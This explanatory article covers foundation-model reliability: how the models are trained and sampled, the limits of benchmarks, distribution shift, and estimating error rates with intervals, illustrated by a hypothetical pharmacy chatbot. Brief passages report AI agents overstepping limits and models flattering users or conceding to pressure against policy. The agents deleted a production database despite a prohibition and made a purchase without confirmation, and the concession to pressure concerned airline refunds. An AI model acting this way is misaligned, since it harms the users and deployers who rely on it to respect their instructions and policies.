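# How reliable are foundation models' predictions, and what can be known before deploying them?

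## What foundation models predict and what reliability means

A foundation model is a machine-learning model that a developer trains once on a broad range of data and people then use for many purposes. The models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are foundation models, and so are some models that forecast the weather or analyze protein sequences. Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues (2021) coined the term in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, a Stanford University report. They chose "foundation" because such a model is unfinished until someone adapts it to a job, either by training it further or just by writing instructions for it.

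The developer trains the model, and the deployer puts it to a particular use. They can be the same organization (OpenAI trains its models and also runs ChatGPT), but often the deployer is a bank, hospital or shop that rents access to someone else's model. Such a deployer knows fairly little about the model. According to *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026), companies like OpenAI, Anthropic and Google usually disclose the date their training data ends, and perhaps its size, but keep its detailed composition private.

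### Pretraining and post-training

Training happens in two broad stages. In the first, pretraining, the developer hides part of the data, has the model guess it, and adjusts the model's parameters to make the next guess a little better. BERT, an early language model from Google, learned by filling gaps in sentences such as "I like ___ sprouts". The models behind today's assistants learn by guessing the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Because the text already contains the right answers, nobody has to label it, so developers can pretrain on trillions of tokens from web pages, books and computer code.

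Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text. Given a question, it may answer, or it may add a second question, because lists of questions are common on the web. It also reproduces whatever was in the data, including misinformation, because if many people write down the same false belief, that belief is a good guess at what comes next.

Post-training turns this text predictor into an assistant. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, divides it into three kinds of training:

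- Supervised fine-tuning teaches form. The model trains on examples of instructions with good responses. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI assistant, needed only about 13,000 of them, according to Barolo.
- Preference tuning teaches taste. People compare several responses to the same request, and training makes the kind they preferred more likely. In the classic version a second model learns to imitate the human judges and scores the responses.
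- Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards uses a program as the judge. A unit test or an exact-match check decides whether the model's output was correct, and training reinforces the outputs that pass.

Only the last of these stages directly checks whether answers are correct, and it works only where a program can do the checking. Preference tuning rewards answers that people like, which can be true answers but also ones that agree with the user. Barolo attributes models' flattery of users partly to this stage.

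### How a model arrives at an answer

When an assistant replies, the model scores every token in its vocabulary, which typically contains tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens. A formula converts the scores into probabilities, and a small program called the decoder picks one token and adds it to the text. The process then repeats.

Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, work through a toy case. A customer-support system has just read a message about a refund, and only four tokens are in play, each standing for an action. The model scores them 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. The probability of option *i* is then

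p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

where z_i is the option's score, the sum runs over all the options, and T is a setting called the temperature. A low temperature piles probability onto the top-scoring option and a high one spreads it out:

| Action | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 1 | Temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the order | 86.9% | 63.7% | 45.3% |
| Escalate the case | 8.7% | 20.2% | 25.5% |
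| Ask for clarification | 4.3% | 14.2% | 21.4% |
| Deny the request | 0.1% | 1.9% | 7.9% |

A decoder can take the most probable option every time, which is called greedy decoding. More commonly, it draws at random in proportion to the probabilities. The system then denies the refund in about 0.1% of runs at temperature 0.5 and about 8% at temperature 2, although the model and its scores are identical in both cases. Any error rate quoted for a model is therefore specific to a temperature, though the person quoting it may not realize this. Deployers may not be able to choose the temperature, since many models that write out intermediate reasoning before answering do not let the user set it.

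The number of possible answers grows rapidly with length. Hydari and Iqbal calculate that a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^94 sequences of just 20 tokens, so nobody can check in advance everything a model might write.

These probabilities describe how sentences tend to continue, but readers can easily mistake them for the chance that the finished sentence is true. In Barolo's example, a model might assign 8% to "participants" and 6% to "women" after the words "The study found that".

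### Weather, proteins and medical records

The same applies to foundation models that don't work with language. Bodnar, Bruinsma and colleagues (2024), in *A Foundation Model for the Earth System*, pretrained a model, Aurora, on more than a million hours of weather and climate data to predict the state of the atmosphere six hours ahead. Longer forecasts come from feeding each forecast back in as the next input. The team then fine-tuned Aurora for several tasks, and it matched or beat the established forecasting system on 74% of air pollution targets and 86% of ocean wave targets. These results are strong, but they are averages over many quantities. *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (2026) cautions that broad pretraining guarantees neither good behaviour in extreme events, which are much of the reason people want forecasts, nor robustness outside the training data.

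Protein models learn by filling in gaps. ESM-1b trained on 250 million protein sequences with some amino acids hidden, according to *A survey of downstream applications of evolutionary scale modeling protein language models*. Researchers later used it and its successors for various other tasks. A later model in the series, ESM-3, can propose proteins that do not exist in nature. One was a fluorescent protein that shared only 58% of its sequence with its closest known relative, and it glowed in the laboratory.

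Medical records are perhaps the most instructive case. *Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers* (Shmatko, Jung and colleagues, 2025) describes Delphi-2M, which adapts the design of a small GPT model to use diagnoses instead of words. The researchers trained it on the histories of about 400,000 people in the UK Biobank, a large research cohort. The model estimates a person's rates of more than 1,000 diseases, and samples from those rates to generate a possible medical future. When the researchers sampled futures for people from the age of 60, about 17% of the diagnoses in the first year were correct, compared with 12–13% for guesses from age and sex alone. Most of the sampled diagnoses were therefore wrong for the individual patient, but the predicted rates closely matched the number of cases that occurred in each age group. The model could reasonably be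 called reliable for estimating how many diabetes clinics a health service will need, but not for telling a patient what will happen next year.

All of these outputs are predictions in the broad sense that they can be right or wrong. A forecast of wave height qualifies, and so does an answer to a question, a label on an image, or a refund that a support system issues against company policy. The model only predicts the next token or the next state of the atmosphere, but the person who uses the output relies on it as a claim about the world or as the correct thing to do. Some outputs, such as a birthday poem, can't be marked right or wrong unless the request set a requirement, such as a particular verse form. For most uses that raise concern, though, it is possible to say what a correct output would have been, even if that takes an expert and some argument.

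### Why general-purpose models made reliability a harder question

Engineers usually start testing a machine's reliability from a list of what it is supposed to do. Bommasani and colleagues identified two features of foundation models that disrupt this approach.

One is emergence, which means that training induces the model's behaviour and nobody constructs it explicitly. Their main example is GPT-3, which OpenAI built with 175 billion parameters, up from 1.5 billion in its predecessor. GPT-3 could take on a new task given only a description in the prompt. OpenAI had not trained it specifically for this, and nobody had expected it. If useful abilities can appear unplanned, so can faults, and a developer cannot write a test for a behaviour it does not know about.

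The other is homogenization, the tendency of many products to rest on the same few models. By 2021 almost every leading language system was adapted from one of a handful of models, so a defect in one of those models could reach all the products built on it. In *On The Risks of Emergent Behavior in Foundation Models*, the statistician Jacob Steinhardt (2021) agreed that these were the right two themes. He argued that emergence means these systems can change quickly, and that the Stanford report had not taken this conclusion far enough.

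Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models*, define reliability as a model's capacity to perform "its intended functions accurately, consistently, and robustly". This definition is sensible, but a general-purpose model has no complete set of intended functions until a deployer supplies one, so nobody can say how reliable it is before then. The National Academies' *Foundation Models for Scientific Discovery and Innovation* (2025) accordingly ties assurance to criteria that an organisation declares in advance, for one specific task and one range of operating conditions.

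The stakes are much higher than in 2021, when the Stanford report cited Google's search engine and a programming assistant as typical deployments. ChatGPT reached an estimated 100 million monthly users within three months of its release, and more than a billion people now use AI. Many systems are also agents, which can take actions. An agent is a foundation model run in a loop, where it plans, calls tools such as a database or a payment system, reads the results and decides what to do next. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists some of their failures. Replit's coding agent deleted a production database despite instructions that forbade it, and OpenAI's Operator made a purchase without the user's confirmation.

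### Four questions in one word

People who ask whether a model is reliable may have any of four things in mind:

- How often is it right?
- Is it right every time, if someone gives it the same task again?
- Is there any sign when it is likely to be wrong?
- How bad are its errors?

The first is accuracy, which most published test scores measure. Two equally accurate assistants can still differ in consistency, meaning how much their answers vary when the same question is repeated. Suppose both answer 90% of questions correctly, but one always fails on the same tenth of the questions, while the other fails on any question one time in ten. Whoever deploys the first can find the topics it gets wrong and route them to a person. The second has no such topics to find, and a customer who asks it the same question twice may get two different answers.

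The question about warning signs concerns confidence, a number between 0 and 1 that estimates the chance that an output is right. The estimate can come from the model or from another method. If confidence is reliable, which depends partly on calibration, a deployer can accept high-confidence answers and have a person check the rest. Otherwise, every answer needs the same scrutiny.

Average scores hide how severe failures are. An agent that causes a catastrophe 1% of the time scores 99%, the same as an agent that formats a date badly 1% of the time. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) describes a mix of mostly benign failures and a few catastrophic ones as the usual pattern for agents. Aviation regulators set a separate target for the worst outcomes, about one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. For similar reasons, Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall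 reliability score and report it separately.

They also count robustness, or whether performance holds up when wording, tools or surroundings change. It seems cleaner to consider robustness within each of the other questions, since accuracy, consistency, confidence and severity can all get worse under distribution shift, when inputs in actual use differ from those in the test.

The evidence so far suggests that these properties do not improve together as models get better, so they still need to be measured separately. Doing so would be redundant only for a model that was never wrong, since it would be perfectly consistent and have no errors to grade. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 and found that accuracy had risen much faster than overall reliability. Calibration had improved noticeably but consistency had not, and smaller models were often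 at least as consistent as larger ones. The study used only two sets of tasks, one with just 26 items, and stronger models have appeared since, so the size of the gap is uncertain, though it is unlikely to have closed by itself.

How much each property matters depends on who checks the output before it takes effect. A programmer who reads every suggested line of code can tolerate an assistant that fails unpredictably one time in ten, but the same failures would probably be unacceptable in an agent that runs unattended.

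### A pharmacy chain's assistant

In an invented example, a pharmacy chain is deciding whether to put an assistant on its website and app, where it would answer 1 million customer questions a year. The chain, as the deployer, would rent a foundation model from a developer, write the instructions, and give the model access to opening hours, stock levels and the leaflets that come with medicines. The assistant could pass a question on to a pharmacist, but it would not dispense anything or change a prescription.

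Most of the pharmacy customers' questions are routine, such as whether a branch is open on Sunday, whether a prescription is ready, or whether the shop stocks a particular sun cream. But some customers will ask whether they can take ibuprofen with their blood pressure tablets, what to do about a missed dose, or how much paracetamol to give a child of a certain weight. The model receives no separate signal that the stakes are higher for these questions, and it produces both kinds of answer in the same way, one token at a time.

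The chain needs all four questions answered for this use, and the developer's published scores were not made for it. It needs to know what share of the answers to its own customers' questions are wrong, and whether two parents who ask the same thing on the same evening are told the same dose. If the assistant is to hand doubtful cases to a pharmacist, the chain needs a way to identify them, and there must be few enough for the pharmacists to handle. It also has to count severe errors, the ones that could do serious harm, separately from the rest. At a million questions a year, a mistake that occurs once in 100,000 answers will reach about ten customers, which is trivial if the mistake is about Sunday opening hours but alarming if it is about a child's dose.

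## Why one test score does not describe a general-purpose model

Before the pharmacy chain can measure how often its assistant is wrong, it has to settle what the assistant is for, which questions it will receive, and what counts as a wrong answer. The error rate depends on all three as well as on the model, so it can change even if the model stays the same.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that the assistant gets 1% of routine questions wrong and 6% of questions about medicines. Its overall error rate is a weighted average,

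E = Σ_g w_g e_g

where w_g is the share of questions in group g and e_g is the error rate within that group. If 10% of customers' questions are about medicines, E is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 6%, or 1.5%. On a test where half the questions are about medicines, the same assistant would get 3.5% wrong. The definition of an error matters too. An answer might give the right dose of ibuprofen but not mention that people with stomach ulcers should avoid it. If the chain decides to count such answers as wrong, the 6% could become 10% overnight.

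Specifying a model's intended use properly takes some work. *Robustness tests for biomedical foundation models should tailor to specifications* (Xian, Baker and colleagues, 2025) includes a test specification for a pharmacy chatbot that handles over-the-counter medicines. The specification covers conversations of up to 12 turns, customers who leave out part of their medical history, drug interactions, dosage limits, typos, and questions about medicines that don't exist. It also lists requests the chatbot should refuse, such as those for prescription drugs.

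### Open-ended uses

A developer can't write a list like that for uses it doesn't know about. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Under the radar?* (2024), which drew on interviews with 16 experts, concluded that this makes it hard to predict when a foundation model could cause harm, and therefore what to test. Developers instead publish scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions. Each benchmark covers only one population of inputs and uses one definition of a wrong answer.

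Scores can vary widely even between benchmarks that supposedly measure the same thing. *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi et al., 2026) compares the results of a small model derived from DeepSeek-R1 on four tests of mathematical reasoning. The model scored 90.5% on GSM8K (school word problems), 59.1% on GPQA (graduate science questions), and 61.8% and 13.3% on the easy and hard versions of OlymMATH (olympiad problems). The hard olympiad problems need far more reasoning than the school ones, while GPQA needs less reasoning than the easy olympiad problems but much more scientific knowledge.

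A benchmark's name can also be misleading about what it tests. Zhou and colleagues found that MedCalcBench largely tests whether a model can pick out the relevant details from the information it is given, although the name suggests medical calculation, a skill that sounds similar to working out a child's dose.

### Where the errors fall

A single score also does not show which inputs the system gets wrong. *Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI* (Burnell, Schellaert and colleagues, 2023), a policy article in Science, gives the example of a system that labelled faces as male or female with 90% accuracy. It mislabelled 34.5% of darker-skinned women but 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. The same system would have scored much higher on a test with only light-skinned faces.

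The paper's other example is a breast cancer screening system that outperformed six radiologists overall but missed several cancers that all six had caught. A hospital deciding whether to replace a radiologist with the system or have both read each scan would need to know about these misses.

Burnell and colleagues recommend that researchers break results down by group and publish the result for every test item. They cite an analysis which found that only 4% of papers at leading AI venues fully reported their results. Breaking results down takes extra work, because somebody has to label each item. Each group also contains fewer items than the whole test, so its error rate is less certain. For the pharmacy chain, it still seems clearly worth separating medicine questions from the rest, since an overall error rate of 1.5% could look fine to anyone who didn't know about the 6%.

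### When real inputs differ from test inputs

Distribution shift can change either part of the formula above. In a bad flu season, medicine questions might rise from 10% to 20% of the total, which would raise the overall error rate from 1.5% to 2.0% even if neither group's error rate changed. The chain could calculate this increase in advance if it had measured the groups separately, but it couldn't calculate the effect of a change in the questions within a group. For example, staff who write test questions will probably spell the medicine's name correctly and state the child's age, while customers typing on their phones may misspell the name, leave out the age, or add irrelevant details.

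*Wrong and More Confident* (2026) reports that adding a misleading detail to each problem on a graduate economics exam lowered language models' share of correct answers by about 13 percentage points on average. The drop was largest on problems the models had rated as easy.

Developers often publish no evidence on this kind of problem, even in medicine. Xian and colleagues examined more than 50 biomedical foundation models and found that 31.4% came with no robustness assessment. The most common evidence, offered for 33.3% of the models, was similar performance on several datasets. This is fairly weak evidence because the relationship between the datasets is generally unknown, and they could all have the same gaps. Developers had evaluated only 9.8% of the models on data from external sites and 5.9% on shifted data. Some may have done more testing in private, but hospitals can't use unpublished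 results to judge a model.

### Equal scores, different behaviour

Two models with the same score on a test can behave differently when the inputs change. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) traces this to underspecification, which means that many different models would do equally well on the test and nothing in the training process determines which one it produces. If every ship in the training photos is on water, a model can learn to recognise either ships or water, and a test with similar photos can't distinguish the two. Burnell and colleagues mention a real classifier that identified ships and horses from backgrounds and watermarks.

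To measure the effect, D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 image classifiers that differed only in their random seed, a number that determines random choices in training such as the model's starting values. On ordinary test photos, their accuracy averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of only 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the photos, it averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. The drop in average accuracy is the effect of distribution shift. The spread widened because pixelation hurt some of these near-identical models more than others, which is the effect of underspecification. A model's accuracy on ordinary photos was almost no help in predicting its accuracy on pixelated ones.

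Starting from a shared pretrained model didn't remove the problem. The team fine-tuned one pretrained model 30 times, and the resulting models again differed by about 0.1 points on ordinary photos but by 1.9 points on photos with very low contrast. They also fine-tuned ten models to detect diabetic eye disease. Two had nearly identical calibration on the four types of camera used in training but markedly different calibration on a fifth. A clinic with the fifth type of camera could not have used the standard test to tell which of the two models it had.

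These models are small and old by current standards, and the larger pretrained model lost less accuracy on distorted photos. But underspecification probably persists in newer models, since a bigger model has more ways of reaching the same score.

### Leaked questions and changing products

A score can also be too high because the model has already seen the questions. Much pretraining data comes from the web, where benchmarks circulate, so a model may reproduce a memorised answer without being able to solve similar problems. The Ada Lovelace Institute compares this to seeing an exam paper before the exam, and warns that developers could also train on test questions deliberately. Zhou and colleagues suspect that questions from the SAT, the US college admissions test, leaked into training data. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 98.3% on that test. Published tests can also have wrong answer keys. *The Answer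 Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports faulty reference answers for 16 of 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, an expert-level benchmark.

The usual defence against leakage is to keep the questions private. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind benchmark of easy tasks, released only 112 of its 544 prompts. The pharmacy chain has an advantage here because its customers' questions have probably never been on the web.

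Products also change after testing. Customers use a model combined with instructions, filters and tools. According to the Ada Lovelace Institute, small changes to such an application can alter its behaviour unpredictably or override its safety features. Even a single version's behaviour varies between runs and when prompts are reworded.

The model behind a name can change. Kelly and colleagues left Gemini 3.5 Flash out of their results because, before their final evaluation, requests for it had begun going to its successor, Gemini 3.6 Flash. A shop that had tested the older model and kept requesting it by name would have given customers answers from a model it had never tested.

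### Failures that do not follow human difficulty

A model that passes university exams can still get simple questions wrong. People tend not to expect this because they judge what a machine can do by what a person would find hard, and someone who can do calculus can also add. The chain therefore can't safely let its assistant answer every question that looks easy and send only the rest to a pharmacist.

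In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) tested this assumption on 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families, released between 2020 and 2023. They used five sets of tasks: additions of numbers with up to 100 digits, anagrams, questions about cities, science questions, and practical jobs such as rearranging a schedule. They tried 15 wordings for each set. They scored each task's difficulty from 0 to 100 using a study in which participants estimated how often an average person would fail it. In a second study, participants judged whether the models' answers were correct.

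The difficulty of a task for humans predicted the models' errors to some extent, with fewer correct answers on harder tasks. But hardly any tasks were easy enough for the models to answer reliably. Even at the lowest difficulty level, no LLaMA model reached 60% accuracy after correcting for guessing, and GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 mainly on medium and hard tasks. The clearest exception was GPT-4's almost perfect performance on the easier science questions.

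The more polished models also declined to answer much less often than the earlier models, and in many of those cases gave wrong answers instead. The participants reliably caught wrong answers only for easy additions and some anagrams, which are simple to check.

These models are now outdated, and the study excluded models that reason at length or use tools. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues later collected dozens of examples of similar faults in newer systems, including OpenAI's o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These examples are anecdotal, so they can't show how common the faults were.

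Later results suggest that models have become much more reliable on easy tasks. On Humanity's First Exam, the five best models got 96–98% of single attempts right, although Kelly and colleagues had chosen tasks that at least one model failed. Individual people got 90.8% on the subset they tried. Across all 18 models, 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception, in tasks such as counting the coffee mugs without steam rising from them.

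How hard a question is for people is still an imperfect guide to how hard it is for a model. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues, 2026) used competition maths problems with difficulty ratings based on secondary school students' results. The researchers trained a simple program to predict, from a model's internal activity before it answered, how difficult each problem would be for the model. When the model was allowed to reason for longer, it solved more problems, but the correlation between the predicted difficulty for the model and the difficulty for students fell from about 0.65 to 0.45. *FlowBench* (2026) reports that, on a test of spatial judgement, people's accuracy fell from 87% to 71% when the questions involved exact distances instead of relations such as left and right, while GPT-6 Astra's fell only from 94% to 86%.

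The likely explanation is that difficulty has different causes in people and models. A long sum is hard for a person because it strains memory and patience. How hard a task is for a language model depends a lot on what its training contained and rewarded. Zhou and colleagues suggested in 2024 that developers had added more difficult material to the training data and penalised answers that sounded unsure.

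In a 2026 study, Zhou and colleagues rated more than 16,000 questions on 18 scales, such as logical reasoning, attention and knowledge of natural science, and found that models failed steadily more often as the demands rose. A program given only these ratings could often predict which questions a model would get right. When shown the ratings for one question the model got right and one it got wrong, the program gave the first a higher chance of success about 84% of the time on familiar kinds of tasks and 75% on entirely new benchmarks, compared with 50% for guessing. This is much better than a hunch about what looks hard, but at 75%, many questions the model gets wrong would still look safe.

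### Scoring reliability before the task is known

In *Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation for Embedding Models* (2023), Park, Julistiono and colleagues at MIT and the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab tried to estimate reliability without choosing a task. A model turns each input into a representation, a long list of numbers that other software can use to produce an answer. The researchers call an input's representation reliable if systems built on it handle that input well, on average, across many tasks. To estimate this in advance, they train several slightly different models and check whether the models agree about the input.

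Comparing the lists of numbers directly doesn't work, because two models can arrange the same knowledge differently. MIT News' *How to assess a general-purpose AI model's reliability before it's deployed* pictures each model's representations as a sphere, where one model might put cats near the South Pole and another might put them in the north. The method therefore compares neighbours:

1. Choose a set of reference inputs. The researchers used 5,000 training images.
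2. In each model, find the 100 reference inputs whose representations are closest to that of the new input.
3. For each pair of models, divide the number of neighbours on both lists by the number on at least one.
4. Combine the results for all pairs into one score.

If two models share 60 of their 100 neighbours, for example, their overlap is 60/140, or 0.43.

Park and colleagues also proved a result that helps explain why this might work. If the same reference input is within a distance ε of the new input in every model's representation space, the variance of the models' predictions for the new input is at most (√2 L ε + σ)². Here L limits how fast a prediction can change as the representation changes, and σ is the standard deviation of the predictions for the reference input. The bound applies only to how much the models disagree, and the variance is also zero if they all make the same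 mistake.

In experiments with small image models, the score correlated positively with reliability in every setting where pretraining and the later tasks used the same dataset, while rival methods sometimes correlated negatively. The correlations were modest, with a Kendall's τ of about 0.17 to 0.42. Ignoring ties, this means the higher-scoring of two images was the more reliable one 59% to 71% of the time.

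The technique's score may help to flag doubtful inputs or compare similar models, but it isn't an error rate. The pharmacy chain could not learn from it whether one medicine answer in 100 or one in 1,000 is wrong, or how harmful the errors are. The experiments also involved image classification, not assistants that write answers. MIT News therefore seems too optimistic in suggesting that people could use the technique to decide whether a model suits a setting without testing it on real data. Training several models is also expensive. A newer variant needs only one model and adds random noise to that model's parameters, but a deployer that rents a model usually can't change its parameters.

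Agreement between models can also be misleading. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports that large language models' representations were more alike on hard problems than on easy ones, with similarity scores of 0.90 and 0.84, although the pattern reversed in mathematics. The study measured similarity differently from the MIT method, so it doesn't refute that method, but it is a reason not to assume that agreement means a model will succeed.

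### What broad benchmarks are good for

Broad benchmarks are still useful. Burnell and colleagues accept that averages give a quick overview and make systems easy to compare. When the gap between two systems' scores is large, their ranking will very probably carry over to a new use. In the 2026 study by Zhou and colleagues, accuracy ranged from 10% for Babbage-002, an old OpenAI model, to 84% for OpenAI's o1, and a pharmacy would not need its own test to choose between those two. Zhou and colleagues agree that average accuracy has some value for choosing a system. However, it is no better than a coin toss at predicting which individual answers will be right, because it gives every question the same chance of being answered correctly.

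A ranking is enough for drawing up a shortlist or following progress in the field. It is also enough for choosing a tool, such as a coding assistant, when someone checks every output and a mistake wastes only a little time. Rankings are much less useful when scores are close, since a different mix of questions could easily reverse a gap of one or two points. They also don't show whether even the best model is good enough. For example, the best of ten models might still get too many children's medicine doses wrong.

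The pharmacy chain could sensibly use published scores to cut a long list of models to about three. It would then have to test those three on its own customers' questions, using its own instructions and leaflets.

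## How to estimate an error rate

Estimating an error rate is like polling. The pharmacy chain can't grade a million answers, so it grades a few hundred. It has to draw a sample of questions from the intended use, decide what counts as an error, grade the answers, compute the error rate, and calculate an interval that shows how far that rate might be from the rate for all its customers. The arithmetic is easy, and the worst mistakes usually come from the sample and the grading.

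### Drawing the sample and defining an error

The assistant isn't running yet, so the questions most similar to those it will receive are the ones customers have already asked through the website's contact form, the search box and the phone line. A program could pick 500 of last year's questions at random and leave the typos in. If employees chose the questions, they would probably favour tidy or memorable ones, and no formula could correct for this afterwards because nobody would know how likely they were to choose each question.

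Past questions are still an imperfect guide, since people may argue with an assistant but can't argue with a contact form. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, using τ-bench, a test in which an agent handles requests from simulated customers of an airline or a shop. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about the same, but GPT-4 Turbo was roughly four times as likely to give in when a customer pressed for something the airline's policy ruled out, such as a refund or an upgrade. A sample of polite, single questions would miss that difference.

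The chain should write down what counts as an error before anyone sees the answers, or the graders may adjust the definition to fit the answers. For example, an answer might count as an error if it states something false or omits a warning in the leaflet that applies to the customer. A definition that is easy to check can be too lenient. Kirgis and colleagues cite a finding that software maintainers would have rejected half of the solutions that passed SWE-Bench, a coding benchmark that runs tests on an agent's code.

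The definition also has to cover cases where the assistant refers the question to a pharmacist. For its first test, the chain requires the assistant to answer every question itself, so that each answer is either right or wrong.

### The rate and its interval

Suppose the chain's pharmacists grade the 500 answers and find 20 wrong. The estimated error rate, p̂, is 20/500, or 4%. Another 500 questions would have given a slightly different number, and the standard error measures the typical size of that variation. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the formula for answers marked simply right or wrong:

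SE = √(p̂(1 − p̂) / n)

For an estimated error rate of 4% with n = 500, the standard error is √(0.04 × 0.96 / 500), or 0.88 percentage points. Miller computes a 95% interval as the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, which gives 2.3% to 5.7%.

This simple interval works well for large samples and middling rates, but less well when errors are rare. With one wrong answer in 500, it would run from −0.2% to 0.6%, and a negative error rate is impossible. The statistician Edwin Wilson published a better interval in 1927. It consists of all the true rates that are reasonably compatible with the observed count:

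[p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

where z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For 20 wrong answers in 500, the formula gives 4.35% ± 1.75 points, or about 2.6% to 6.1%. For one wrong answer in 500, it gives 0.04% to 1.1%.

At a million questions a year, the chain should therefore expect between 26,000 and 61,000 wrong answers. The 95% means that if the chain repeated the whole test many times with new samples, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. The interval accounts only for chance in which questions were sampled, not for biased sampling, mistakes by the graders or later changes to the product.

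A narrower interval takes many more questions because its width shrinks only with the square root of the sample size. Four times as many questions with the same 4% error rate would give an interval from 3.2% to 5.0%. Intervals for parts of the sample are much wider. If 50 of the 500 questions were about medicines and the assistant got 5 of those wrong, its estimated error rate on medicines would be 10%, with an interval from 4.3% to 21%. The chain could instead sample 250 medicine questions and 250 routine ones, estimate each rate separately, and weight the two by their shares of real traffic to get the overall rate. The sample might still contain no severe errors even if the assistant sometimes makes them, so estimating their rate requires a different method.

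Some of the variation comes from the model's own randomness. Asking each question several times and averaging the scores reduces this part, but not the variation due to which questions the chain drew. In Miller's example, the chance of a right answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions. Asking every question twice cuts the variance (the square of the standard error) by a third, and asking four times cuts it by half, but no number of repeats can cut it by more than two thirds. Miller advises against lowering the temperature just to get steadier scores, because the error rate depends on the temperature.

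### Related questions

These formulas assume that the questions are independent. Suppose the chain had collected only 100 real questions and employees had written five versions of each to reach 500. If the assistant gets either all five versions of each question right or all five wrong, the extra 400 answers add no information, and the effective sample size is 100.

The usual remedy is a clustered standard error, which adds a term for questions in the same group:

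SE_clustered = √(SE² + (1/n²) Σ_c Σ_i Σ_{j≠i} (s_ic − s̄)(s_jc − s̄))

Here s_ic is the score of question i in group c, and s̄ is the average score. The product is positive when two questions from one group both score above or both score below average, so the standard error grows if questions in the same group tend to be answered correctly or incorrectly together. In the example with five versions of each question, the standard error rises from 0.88 to 1.96 points. The Wilson interval for 4 wrong answers in 100 is 1.6% to 9.8%, so the chain could expect between 16,000 and 98,000 wrong answers a year.

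The effect of clustering varies widely between real benchmarks. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that accounting for clustering tripled the standard error, from 0.44 points to 1.34. On RACE-H, another reading test, the standard error rose by only 10%. On MGSM, which repeats the same maths problems in several languages, it almost doubled. There is no safe rule of thumb, so the chain has to record which questions belong together and calculate the effect from its own data. Several questions from one customer form a group, and so do repeated answers to one question, according to *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for these calculations.

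Many evaluators still don't do this. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Messing's finding that typical evaluation software produces standard errors that are 40% to 60% too small.

### Comparing two models

The chain has about three models on its shortlist, and it should give all of them the same questions. Suppose the first gets 20 of the 500 wrong and the second gets 30 wrong, so the gap is 2 percentage points. If the chain treats these as two unrelated results, the standard error of the gap is

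√(SE_A² + SE_B²) = 1.38 points

and the 95% interval runs from −0.7 to 4.7 points. The second model might not be worse at all.

But some questions are hard for both models, and these say nothing about which is better. Suppose both models got the same 16 questions wrong, the first alone got another 4 wrong, and the second alone got another 14 wrong. Miller recommends taking the difference in score on each question and computing the standard error of those differences. For right-or-wrong answers, this is approximately

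SE_paired = √([(b + c)/n − ((b − c)/n)²] / n)

where b and c are the numbers of questions that only one of the two models got wrong, here 4 and 14. The result is 0.84 points, so the interval for the gap shrinks to between 0.3 and 3.7 points. The same thousand answers now give fairly good evidence that the first model is better, without any extra grading.

Miller also gives a formula for how many questions a comparison needs. For an 80% chance of detecting a true gap δ at the usual 5% significance level, the number is

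n = (1.96 + 0.84)² V / δ²

where V is the variance of the per-question differences. In the pharmacy's case V is 0.0356, so detecting a gap of 2 points takes about 700 questions. With 500, the chain had only about a two-in-three chance of detecting it. In Miller's own example, where the two models' scores differ more from question to question, detecting a gap of 3 points takes 969 questions.

If the chain picks the model that scored best on these 500 questions, that score is probably due at least a little to luck. Ideally, the chain should measure the model's error rate again on new questions.

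### Wrong answer keys

Everything so far assumes that the graders are right, but even published answer keys contain mistakes. *SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reports examples in τ-bench. In one airline task, the policy allowed the agent to compensate a customer for a delayed flight only after changing or cancelling the booking. The customer wanted neither, but the key required the agent to send a $150 certificate, so an agent that followed the policy failed the task.

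Kirgis and colleagues found faults in 25 of the 50 airline tasks, and later learned that Cuadron and colleagues had already reported many of them. In nine tasks the key contradicted the policy, in eight the simulated customer's instructions were ambiguous, and in eight the database or the grading contained an error. Kirgis and colleagues then recalculated the scores of 13 models without these 25 tasks. The average share of tasks that a model completed on all five attempts rose from 20.8% to 40.0%.

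Part of that rise may come from how the researchers looked for faults. They started with tasks that almost every agent failed, a method that finds keys that reject correct behaviour but tends to miss keys that accept wrong behaviour. τ-bench also has keys that accept wrong behaviour. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) reports that an agent that does nothing scores 38% on the airline tasks. In some of these tasks the agent should refuse the request, and the grader mainly checks whether the database ends up in the correct state, so an agent that never replies also passes.

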